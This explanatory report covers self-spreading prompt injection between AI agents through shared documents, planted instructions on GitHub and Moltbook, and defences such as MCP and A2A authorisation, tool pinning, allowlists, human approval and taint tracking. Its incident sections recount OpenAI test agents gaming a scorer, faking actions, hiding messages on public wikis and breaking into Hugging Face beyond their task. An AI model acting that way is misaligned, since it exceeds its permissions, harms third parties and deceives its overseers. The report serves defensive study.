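Blocking connections to unknown services would have stopped the main attack. The researchers argue that the service matters less than it seems, because the assistant had already written the goal and the instruction to pass it on into its draft before contacting the service. In a log they cite as an example, from GPT-OSS-120B, the service only lengthened what the assistant had written. But the service also repaired the text at every hop, and the researchers acknowledge that their main results don't measure how well an assistant can reproduce the whole attack alone.

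The researchers ran a version without the service on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 of the settings. The text fully infected 21% of assistants. It reached hop 1 in 38% of runs, hop 2 in 30%, hop 3 in 12% and hop 4 in 5%. After correcting for runs that ended early, they estimated p at 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.85.

The planted text usually failed to spread because an assistant left it out of a new document altogether. Compromised assistants omitted it from 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hop and from about 65% at the next two. When they included it, they copied the instruction to pass it on word for word at least 72% of the time.

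The kind of document seemed to matter too. The text reached a second assistant in half of the healthcare runs, where staff regularly write structured briefings for one another, but in a tenth of the runs about personal productivity. Each kind had few runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The difference between these results and those in the main table cannot be attributed to the service alone, because the model was also different and this test counted only full infections. The search for good wording was also much smaller, and none of the changes it tried improved on the starting text. The researchers regard the results as a lower bound. The test shows that planted text can pass from document to document with no outside help, at least on one fairly weak model.

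### Why the results look worse than those for messages

Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that self-spreading ideas were a limited threat, and they could not get a text to spread beyond its first reader on a simulated social network. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, however, every model tested in full let the goal spread. These findings conflict less than they seem to.

One reason texts spread through shared documents is that an agent asked to write a document can pass on the text as part of that work, whereas sending it by message takes the agent away from its task. The next assistant reads the document because its user asked it to, so it has less reason to be suspicious than an agent reading a stranger's post. The attacker's service also prevented the dilution that had weakened texts on the social network.

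The attack also took more effort to develop for GPT-5.6 Luna than for GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers measured effort in jobs, each testing one version of the wording in one practice setting. GPT-OSS-120B took 109 jobs and $1.71 of model use. Luna took 4,002 jobs and $198.58, not counting the cost of the AI agent that ran the search. For a long stretch of the Luna search, few attempts reached a second assistant. If the researchers had stopped after the first thousand jobs, they would probably have reported that Luna resisted the attack.

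The researchers stopped the search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs to save money. By then, about 20% of attempts were reaching a second assistant, compared with about 10% for Luna at a similar stage. The researchers expect that a longer search would have succeeded, and that stronger models make an attack more expensive rather than impossible. Luna's history supports this, but Luna is only one model. They tested no Claude models with shared documents, and in the message experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had resisted even a search aimed specifically at it.

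Finally, the assistants had almost no protection. OpenClaw saves text to memory without checking it and by default lets an assistant contact any public website. The researchers found that a simple classifier could spot the planted instructions in memory, but the main test didn't use one. It also didn't include the kind of short warning about self-spreading text that had nearly stopped transmission between agents in *Mind Viruses*.

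The simulated users offered no protection either. The researchers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, so no simulated user could notice an odd paragraph at the end of a report and delete it before sending the file, as some real users would.

### Planted text in real shared files

All of these experiments start with an attack already in a document. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, measured how often such attacks appear on GitHub, where software projects' agents routinely receive text written by strangers. They searched about 143 million issues, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items, and another four in the introductory files of more than two million projects.

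More than half of the 43 attacks targeted the project's own agents for sorting reports, reviewing code or running automated checks. About one in five used the real names of an agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing the hidden comments stopped all of the attacks.

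The search would have missed an attack written in visible text, and a false company preference might well be written that way. A low rate is also less reassuring when an attack can spread, since the attacker needs only one assistant to read one document. Still, finding 43 cases in 143 million items suggests that few people were trying such attacks on GitHub in 2025 and 2026.

Two thirds of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found in issues, proposed changes and comments had a legitimate purpose. Projects used it to coordinate their own agents, which left one another notes about who had claimed a job, how much was done and what to do next. This use grew fivefold in four months. Anyone who can post a comment can imitate such a note, and in ten projects the notes included records that someone had approved a change or bypassed a check.

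## Groups of agents acting together: the recorded cases

The agents that leave one another notes on GitHub do so because people set them up that way. In 2026, agents at OpenAI began leaving notes without being asked, and hundreds of them used the notes to organise a break-in at another company. This is the best-documented case of AI agents acting as a group, though it differs from the attacks described so far because no attacker was behind it.

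"Acting together" can mean three different things:

- Many agents follow one planted instruction. If assistants at fifty firms read the caterer's brochure and each places an order, the caterer gets fifty orders, but no assistant needs to know that the others exist.
- Agents divide a task. They tell one another what they are working on, hand out jobs and share results. The task itself may come from a user, a developer or an attacker.
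- Agents form a plan that nobody gave them. They settle on a target or a method through their own messages.

Deleting the planted text should stop agents that are only following it, but it won't stop agents that came up with a plan themselves and could do so again.

### Many agents following one message

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from the Norwegian research institute Simula, covers 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments collected over 72 hours that month. The researchers counted 506 prompt injections aimed at agents reading the site, about one for every 45 posts and comments. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed the injections.

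People were behind at least some of the agents' hostile posts. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* quotes one of the researchers, Riegler, on the agents that tried hardest to manipulate others: "They were instructed to have this behaviour." A hostile post by an agent may therefore be a person's attack, carried out through the agent.

A test by security researchers at Zenity Labs, reported in The Decoder, is better evidence that many agents will act on one message. The researchers posted links on several Moltbook forums to a website they controlled. Within a week, more than 1,000 separate agent endpoints in over 70 countries had visited the site a total of more than 1,600 times. Agents on Moltbook run at intervals to check for new posts, and each visit meant that an agent had read a post and followed the link by itself.

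The visits did no harm, and the researchers deliberately went no further. An agent that opens a link might still refuse to delete a file, so the test doesn't show how many agents would have carried out a damaging request. It also doesn't show that the agents cooperated, because as far as anyone can tell, each of the thousand agents responded directly to the researchers' post and not to a message relayed by another agent.

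The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a single injection could spread through the whole network, because one agent's output is another's input. There is little sign of this so far. Papadopoulos and colleagues later found no clear case on Moltbook of an idea passing from agent to agent for long.

### Agents sharing answers on a German wiki

*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September 2026) reports that, beginning in May, agents turned DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, into a message board. A group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found more than 15,000 edits by agents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six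 weeks, under 3,700 self-chosen names. Since an agent can sign with any name, 3,700 is only a rough guide to how many took part.

According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the OpenAI agents that posted messages on a public wiki seem to have been taking a test of web research. The researchers who found the messages think that OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web but not to post on it. On the wiki, agents shared answers, ways to cheat and ways to hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backup pages, and one told the others where to look if its page vanished. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting researcher at King's College London, thought some of their edits were attempts to hack the wiki, but OpenAI disputed this.

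Five days later, Satter and Seetharaman reported similar messages on other wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners (*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). Six groups of investigators had looked for them. One counted 18 more sites and Von Arx's group counted 23, though Reuters couldn't verify every claim. The reporters described the behaviour as in some ways closer to spam than to hacking.

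OpenAI first told Reuters that it could not respond to findings it had not been able to review, and that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story.

In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the episode a case of misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend), similar to others it had already disclosed. It said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised a framework. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

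The messages are good evidence that agents pooled their work, but weaker evidence of why they did, because the investigators could see only what the agents had posted in public.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published an account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their own account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

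The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models write before they act. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, and the investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where noted.

No outsider had poisoned these agents. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a code as proof. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks, the flaw doesn't allow a break-in, which the test's makers had not intended. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

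OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them apart. On 8 July, one agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could see what it wrote, and asked them for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, downloaded four private code repositories.

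OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test. It later found that ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents in finished products would do the same.

### What the agents wanted

METR's investigators inferred that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without breaking into anything. But some had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the specified flaw. They hoped to find records of other runs at Hugging Face that would show how to fool this scorer.

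OpenAI had never included that check in its version of the test. The agents could have handed in their codes and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

The evidence for the motive comes from what the agents wrote while deciding. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven expressed interest in the scorer, and for about 60 this was the main reason. For about 30, the main reason was to get solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully.

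OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The two accounts probably describe much the same behaviour, since a record of an earlier run could contain both a solution and a clue about the scorer. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

### How they divided the work

One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and became the board's main organiser. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of the job, and other coordinators took over.

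The agents also made rules. An agent could post "HOLD" to make others wait, or "VETO" to block a proposal. In one case, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied, although both were using a computer that agents had broken into.

The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when none of them replied. Agents overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause.

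Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest. Organisers looked for agents with little computing budget left and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Some hesitated, and recruiters pressed them to keep their promises. The experiments gave the group information that no agent could have collected alone, because an agent normally stops running before the scoring starts.

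Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They also could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

### How long it went unnoticed

OpenAI did not connect its own tests with the attack until nine days after the agents broke into Hugging Face, although it had seen warning signs since May.

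| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using a message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' messages, but they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic crashes a shared service, and OpenAI's repairs erase the messages |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
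| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI used monitors elsewhere to read models' reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

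The attack shrank before anyone deliberately stopped it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, and the attack's eleven most important coordinators were all gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs, because so many stopped at once and they had not seen agents discuss a time when many budgets would run out together. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

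Agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when OpenAI began shutting down the tests. It has since introduced stricter rules on when to halt a run.

No agent called for help, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that had considered telling a person what was going on. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task.

### Whose plan was it?

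OpenAI calls these "dangerous actions that no human directed", and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. No agent seems to have designed the whole attack either. One agent thought a Hugging Face dataset might be useful and asked whether anyone had a login. A day later, another found working logins that people had left exposed online. On 11 July, a third saw that a break-in was possible, dropped its other work and set up a place on the board to organise it.

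However, the agents' original goal came from OpenAI, which had asked them to pass a hacking test. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of this training. But the agents chose the target and the method themselves. This is much stronger evidence of independent planning than the talk of excluding teammates in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, because these agents carried out their plan.

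Many of the agents knew that they were going too far. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

Messages from other agents could lead an agent to set aside its doubts. In an example from OpenAI, an agent had paused because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent, which was taking the same test and had no authority to approve anything, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

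The incident didn't involve planted instructions, but it is relevant to them because a model that takes an order from an unknown agent may well take one from an attacker who posts in the same place and style. The agents noticed that anyone could post under any name, and after one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys for this purpose. But a signature showed only that two messages came from the same agent, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

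The incident also shows the limits of deleting messages. OpenAI's repairs erased the first board on 6 July, but agents had built another by 8 July. The deletion did not remove the tendency to look for other agents, because that tendency was in the model.

According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running a different OpenAI model in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. The material worked much like a planted instruction, since it stayed in storage until a later agent read it and acted, though nobody had left it there as a trap.

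### What a combined attack would leave behind

A complete attack like the one in the office example, carried out by a group of agents, would require text planted by an outsider, a delay, spread from agent to agent, and joint action. Each case above lacks at least one of these.

| Case | Outsider's planted text | Wait | Spread between agents | Joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity Labs' test on Moltbook | Yes, but harmless | Only until the agents next checked the site | Not shown | Many agents did the same thing separately |
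| German wiki | None found | Yes, on pages that stayed online | Yes | Agents shared answers and kept copies of their messages |
| Hugging Face | No | Yes, on the message board | Yes | Agents divided the work and carried out their own plan |

If an outsider did carry out a combined attack, the main evidence would be their text, in an email, web page or file older than anything the agents wrote about it. Copies would later appear in the memories or messages of agents that had never read the original. Several agents would take related actions soon after the trigger, and no request from their users would explain those actions.

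Investigators would need the outsider's text to identify an attack, because the rest of the trail could look much the same without an attacker. In the Hugging Face case, the messages lead back to an agent asking for help, and its reasoning shows how it got the idea. Investigators of the German wiki had no such reasoning to read, so they linked the wiki to other sites by looking for identical strings of text, similar usernames and the same obscure questions, such as the rate of cancer in Iowa. This method would work less well if each agent put a planted instruction into its own words.

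Some of the evidence might also be missing or false. The German wiki's moderator deleted pages and OpenAI's repairs erased a message board, both for good reasons. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained actions that the agents had faked. These fakes were small tests meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but a record of an agent's actions is less useful if the agent can change it.

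If the attack crossed from one company to another, each would have only part of the evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face realised that they were probably investigating the same incident when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

Investigators could also run the agents again without the suspected text. If the agents no longer acted together, the text was probably the cause. This test requires the same model, which may be hard to get after a serious incident. OpenAI had locked away the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not run it.

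## Identity, permissions and the rules of the protocols

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face signed their messages, but the others couldn't tell from a signature whether an order made sense. Similarly, software that follows the rules of MCP and A2A can establish who is calling and what the caller is allowed to do, but not the purpose of the call. Most of the controls that could interrupt a delayed attack therefore come from the people who build and run agents.

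### MCP's login rules, 2024 to 2026

When an agent opens a file in an online file store, the store must check whose files it may show. MCP does this with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program use a person's account at another without receiving the password. The user logs in at an authorisation server, which gives the agent's client a token, a string of characters that represents certain permissions. The client sends the token with every request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the MCP server then checks that the token is valid, was issued for that server and covers the request.

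MCP's maintainers added these rules in stages:

| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None required |
| March 2025 | First set of rules, based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | MCP servers check tokens and leave issuing them to an authorisation server; clients must name the server that each token is for |
| November 2025 | Clients can request further permissions as they need them, and can identify themselves through a document at a web address |
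| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorisation server a reply names, and must not reuse one server's credentials with another |

The first version had no such requirements because developers mostly ran Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools on their own computers, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The March 2025 version also introduced labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, according to the MCP changelog. A server writes its own labels, so a hostile server can label a destructive tool harmless.

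The June 2025 revision of MCP did the most to limit what a stolen token can do. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, wrote at the time that MCP servers no longer had to handle logins or issue tokens themselves. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog, naming the intended server prevents malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Under the current rules, a server must reject any token issued for another service and must not pass such tokens on.

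The July 2026 revision addresses the risk that a client using many servers will send a login code from one authorisation server to another, which might be hostile. The client can prevent this with little effort by checking the name in the reply. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that this check and the revision's other authorisation changes apply established OAuth practice and add no new concepts.

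Authorisation as a whole is still optional under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), so a developer can publish a server with no login. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri therefore overstate the change when they write in *The New MCP Specification* that the update forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1.

### What the July revision left to developers

Until July 2026, a Model Context Protocol server could open a session with each client and use a session ID to keep track of what had happened so far. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of these sessions. Each request now contains everything the server needs, so a company can run many copies of a server and let any of them answer. Removing sessions also leaves attackers with no session ID to steal.

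Some servers still have to keep information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. They now issue a handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back with later calls. The maintainers say this often works better than sessions did, because the model can see the handle and use it across several tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But a model that can see the handle may also copy it into its saved notes or a message to another agent. A server should therefore check both that the handle exists and that the caller owns it.

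Zavodchik and colleagues at the security company Akamai warn that an attacker who guessed a handle could take over another user's unfinished task. The specification tells developers to verify such data but doesn't prescribe a method. The same is true of the extra information that clients can now attach to requests. This information isn't signed, so a server that trusted a field containing "administrator" would give administrator powers to anyone who entered that word.

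The maintainers are also phasing out Roots, a feature that listed the folders a server should work in. This removes little protection. According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, Roots were only advisory and never confined a server to those folders. The operating system and the server's developer already had to enforce that limit.

The revised specification keeps its token rules and tightens several of them, so Zavodchik overstated the change in telling SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries now depend entirely on how developers implement them. One new rule lets a server ask the user for something only while handling a client request. According to the maintainers, every such question can now be traced to something the user or their agent started. That should stop unsolicited prompts, but the sandwich order in the office example also began with something an employee started.

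### Signed agent cards in A2A

In A2A, the publisher of an agent card can sign it. The publisher first puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order, so that the same content always produces the same string, and then signs that string with a private key. The calling agent's software rebuilds the string, fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a word in the list of skills, the check fails. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the official development kits include this code, so developers don't have to write it.

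Signing an agent's card is optional in A2A. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, from the software company API7, explains that callers should verify a signature if there is one, but that the calling agent's operator must decide which signers to trust and what to do when a key is withdrawn. Without that decision, verification gives little protection, because a hostile owner can correctly sign a hostile card.

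### Why a genuine message can still be wrong

Suppose the office has followed every rule so far. The events assistant tells the purchasing assistant to use the preferred caterer. The message comes from the events assistant, nobody has altered it, and the token is valid. It passes every check because the attacker forged nothing. The events assistant is passing on what it read in the firm's own notes, much as Google's triage agent passed on a stranger's order from a trusted account.

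Signed software has the same weakness. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that the signature on an MCP server's code also covers any routine hidden in it. The signature proves who released the code, but not what the code does with the data it receives.

The NSA recommends signing individual messages and giving them an expiry time, to prevent an attacker from capturing one and resending it later. The expiry time doesn't stop a delayed attack that plants an instruction in a note, because an agent that acts on the note six weeks later writes a new message with a new expiry time.

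None of this makes authentication useless. If the purchasing assistant accepted orders from anyone, the caterer wouldn't have needed a brochure.

### How many servers follow the rules

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, which anyone could query for more than 5,000 records.

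They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common flaw involved dynamic registration, which lets a client unknown to the server register itself. Of the servers tested, 114 let an anonymous client choose any address for receiving login codes. An attacker could register their own address and take over a user's access if the user followed the attacker's link and approved the login. The July revision deprecates dynamic registration, but the maintainers wait at least twelve months before removing a deprecated feature.

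The researchers tested only OAuth servers that offered dynamic registration, and had to leave out hundreds that they couldn't reach or that companies had restricted. The figure of 119 out of 119 is therefore not an estimate for all OAuth servers. All their results predate the July revision.

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found fewer open servers in a much smaller sample taken from two public directories. Seven of the 76 reachable servers were open, all of them among the 20 not hosted by Smithery, a commercial platform that puts a login in front of every server. Developers apparently tend to accept their hosting platform's defaults, though careful developers may also prefer platforms that require a login.

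Sohail also describes a drawback of logins. If a server requires an account, a company without one can't scan the server's tool descriptions for planted text before connecting. Of the 76 servers, 63 required an account.

### Pinned tool descriptions

Pinning a tool description prevents the kind of swap used in the WhatsApp demonstration, because the model sees only the version the user approved.

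Pinning still seems to be rare. *SchemaCaps* (2026) tested what happens when an approved tool starts to accept a wider range of inputs. None of the six set-ups whose behaviour the researchers could determine, including the official Python and TypeScript development kits, prompted for approval again. The public directories don't help much either. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so a client can't use it to detect a changed definition. Among servers with several listed versions, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier.

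The main drawback of pinning whole definitions is more prompts. *SchemaCaps* counts 2,004 new approvals that this would require for changes to existing tools. Skipping the 807 that involved only a description or title would cut the prompts by 40%, but the description is where an attacker would put an instruction to the model. A company could instead have one person review changes for everyone, through a gateway such as Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, which compares tool definitions with an approved baseline. The gateway blocks calls when one of its own checks fails, which is safer but means that a fault in the gateway stops work.

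A tool can also change what it does while its description stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a check that sends a tool fixed test requests and compares the answers with earlier ones. In a test with swapped tools, the check cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%, but it accepted four of seven changes that came through a registry.

In the office, pinning would have done nothing because the caterer's line was in a brochure. Pinning would have broken the chain at entry if the line had been in a tool description.

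### Narrow, short-lived credentials

A narrow credential limits the damage a compromised agent can do. The NSA cites an MCP server for GitHub that had access to all of a user's public and private projects, which let malicious or compromised tools copy private material into public view. A token limited to one project would have prevented this.

MCP's rules encourage clients to start with few permissions and request more when a server refuses a call. Each new request should include the permissions the client already has, so that it doesn't lose them. This saves repeated logins, but an agent that works for a long time may collect nearly every permission it has ever needed. Whoever issues a token largely decides how long it lasts. In May 2026, the NSA criticised the specification for not requiring expiry, renewal or withdrawal of tokens.

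A credential that expires within an hour is mainly useful against theft. Such a credential wouldn't have stopped the caterer, because the purchasing assistant would have got a new one when the lunch request arrived. A spending limit would have applied at the action stage and capped the loss, but a fairly priced sandwich order would have passed.

Servers can also recheck permissions just before an action runs. In the system described in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), software outside the model checks the caller's identity and permissions at each call, and again after a person approves the action. If an administrator withdraws a permission while the request is waiting, the action doesn't go ahead. This would help a firm that discovered the brochure before the lunch order went out.

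### Authority that shrinks with each delegation

When one agent hands a task to another, it can pass on only the permissions the task needs. If A(n) is the set of actions the agent at step n may take, then A(n+1) must be a subset of A(n). Syed describes the alternative in A2A, where the second agent inherits all the trust placed in the first.

In the office example, the employee asked the mail assistant only for a summary. Permission to read one brochure and write one reply doesn't include permission to change the shared notes, so the attack would fail when the assistant tried to save the line there. If the line had already reached the notes, limiting permissions would help less, because an employee who asks for a lunch for twenty people does authorise somebody to buy food. The purchasing assistant could place that one order with the caterer but couldn't sign a contract for the whole year.

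Setting these limits is difficult because somebody has to work out what each task needs. If the limits are too tight, the mail assistant can't save a supplier's new phone number, which the firm may want it to do. Developers also lack an agreed way to narrow permissions as they pass from one company to another, and Zhou and colleagues cite the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, as calling the problem unresolved. Some existing chains already have security gaps: of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 used a login at a further service, and 12 of those applied a standard protection to the first login but not the second.

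### Separating readers from agents that can act

A developer can separate agents that read outsiders' text from agents that spend money or run programs. The NSA recommends dividing components into trust zones, so that a privileged model doesn't accept unchecked data from a part of the system that outsiders can reach.

The office already had a version of this separation, since the mail assistant that read the brochure could not buy anything. But it could write to notes that the other two assistants treated as the firm's own, which undid the separation. The firm would have to stop the mail assistant from writing there to break the chain at storage. It could break the chain at the spread stage by letting information cross only through fixed fields, such as a date, a price and a phone number, which would leave no place for a claim like "The firm prefers this caterer for every occasion."

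Fixed fields also keep out useful information that nobody anticipated, such as a supplier's warning that its kitchen can't guarantee nut-free food. This is probably why many developers let their agents exchange ordinary sentences.

### Permitted destinations

An outbound list names the addresses that an agent's software may contact, and a proxy or the operating system blocks all others. The model does not enforce the list, so planted text cannot bypass it by manipulating the model. Syed recommends applying such limits in the operating system or container, so that they hold even if the server's own checks fail. Such a list would have blocked connections to the attacker's service in the main test of *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

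A list of approved destinations works less well when data can leak through a destination on the list. In the GitHub case, private material moved from one part of GitHub to another, and any list that allowed the agent to do its job would have included GitHub. An agent that researches suppliers on the open web also can't do much with twenty approved addresses. Lists need upkeep too, because servers move. *Same Name, Different Server* found that 4.2% of servers with several listed versions had moved to a different host. A client that pinned the host would detect the change, but someone would still have to check whether the move was legitimate.

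The office equivalent is a list of approved suppliers. If the caterer isn't on it, the chain stops at the action stage, whatever is in the notes, but the order goes through if the firm has used the caterer before. The list also doesn't stop an assistant from repeating the line in a document for a partner firm, since staff email that firm regularly.

### Human approval

The remaining control is to ask a person before any consequential action. In the office, this could have broken the chain at the action stage, but the sandwich order looked normal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new difficulty with agents, since the action itself may not contain the information a person needs to judge it.

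The firm might do better to ask for approval before an assistant saves a note. If the mail assistant had asked "Save that the firm prefers this caterer?" on the day the brochure arrived, the employee would have known at once that it wasn't true. This would stop the attack before the false note is stored, but it would also add a prompt for every note an assistant tries to save, and most of those notes are harmless.

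### Approval fatigue and the replies to it

Many researchers object that people stop reading approval prompts when they get too many. The evidence for this is fairly good. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched prompts off altogether. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and growing less careful over time. These reports come from users who had trouble or volunteered their experience, so they don't show how often approval works.

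One response is to ask for approval less often. A developer can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it may act freely because it can't reach anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The sandbox has to be set up correctly, but it suits the office fairly well. An assistant could draft menus without asking but would still need approval to place an order with an outside firm.

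People who see fewer prompts don't necessarily answer them more carefully, however. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance, including when the agent should ask for approval. These users saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond their request, but approved a larger share of those prompts. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that the agents carried out. The comparison isn't quite even, because these users saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to review.

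Another option is to let people approve a whole plan instead of each step. This reduces interruptions, but a step such as "order lunch from the preferred caterer" looks as reasonable in a plan as it does in its own approval prompt.

Developers can also have a second AI model decide whether to approve an agent's actions, as Anthropic does in Claude Code's auto mode. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that an AI reviewer was often the only alternative to constant permission prompts in commercial agents, and that users might have little control over it. Unlike a person, a model doesn't get bored of reviewing requests. But if it reads the same notes as the agent, they may mislead it in the same way.

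The most promising response is probably to improve the approval prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone, so that people can focus on those that can't. For a delayed attack, the prompt would also have to show where the request came from. An employee who saw that the firm's supposed preference came from the caterer's brochure would probably cancel the order. But the software can show this only if it recorded the source six weeks earlier and kept it with the note.

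## Tracking untrusted text from the moment it is read

Information-flow control tracks where an agent's text came from by attaching labels, often called taint. The program around the model labels text from outsiders as untrusted, along with everything an agent derives from it, and stops labelled text from driving risky actions. Nobody has to recognise the attack, because the program checks the text's source rather than its wording.

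The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that in the 1970s, computer scientists worked out the rules for tracking untrusted data in ordinary software. Tracking it in agents is harder because a language model mixes together everything in its input.

### How labels spread

The simplest version has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). When a model produces new text from several sources, the new text is trusted only if all the sources were:

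T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

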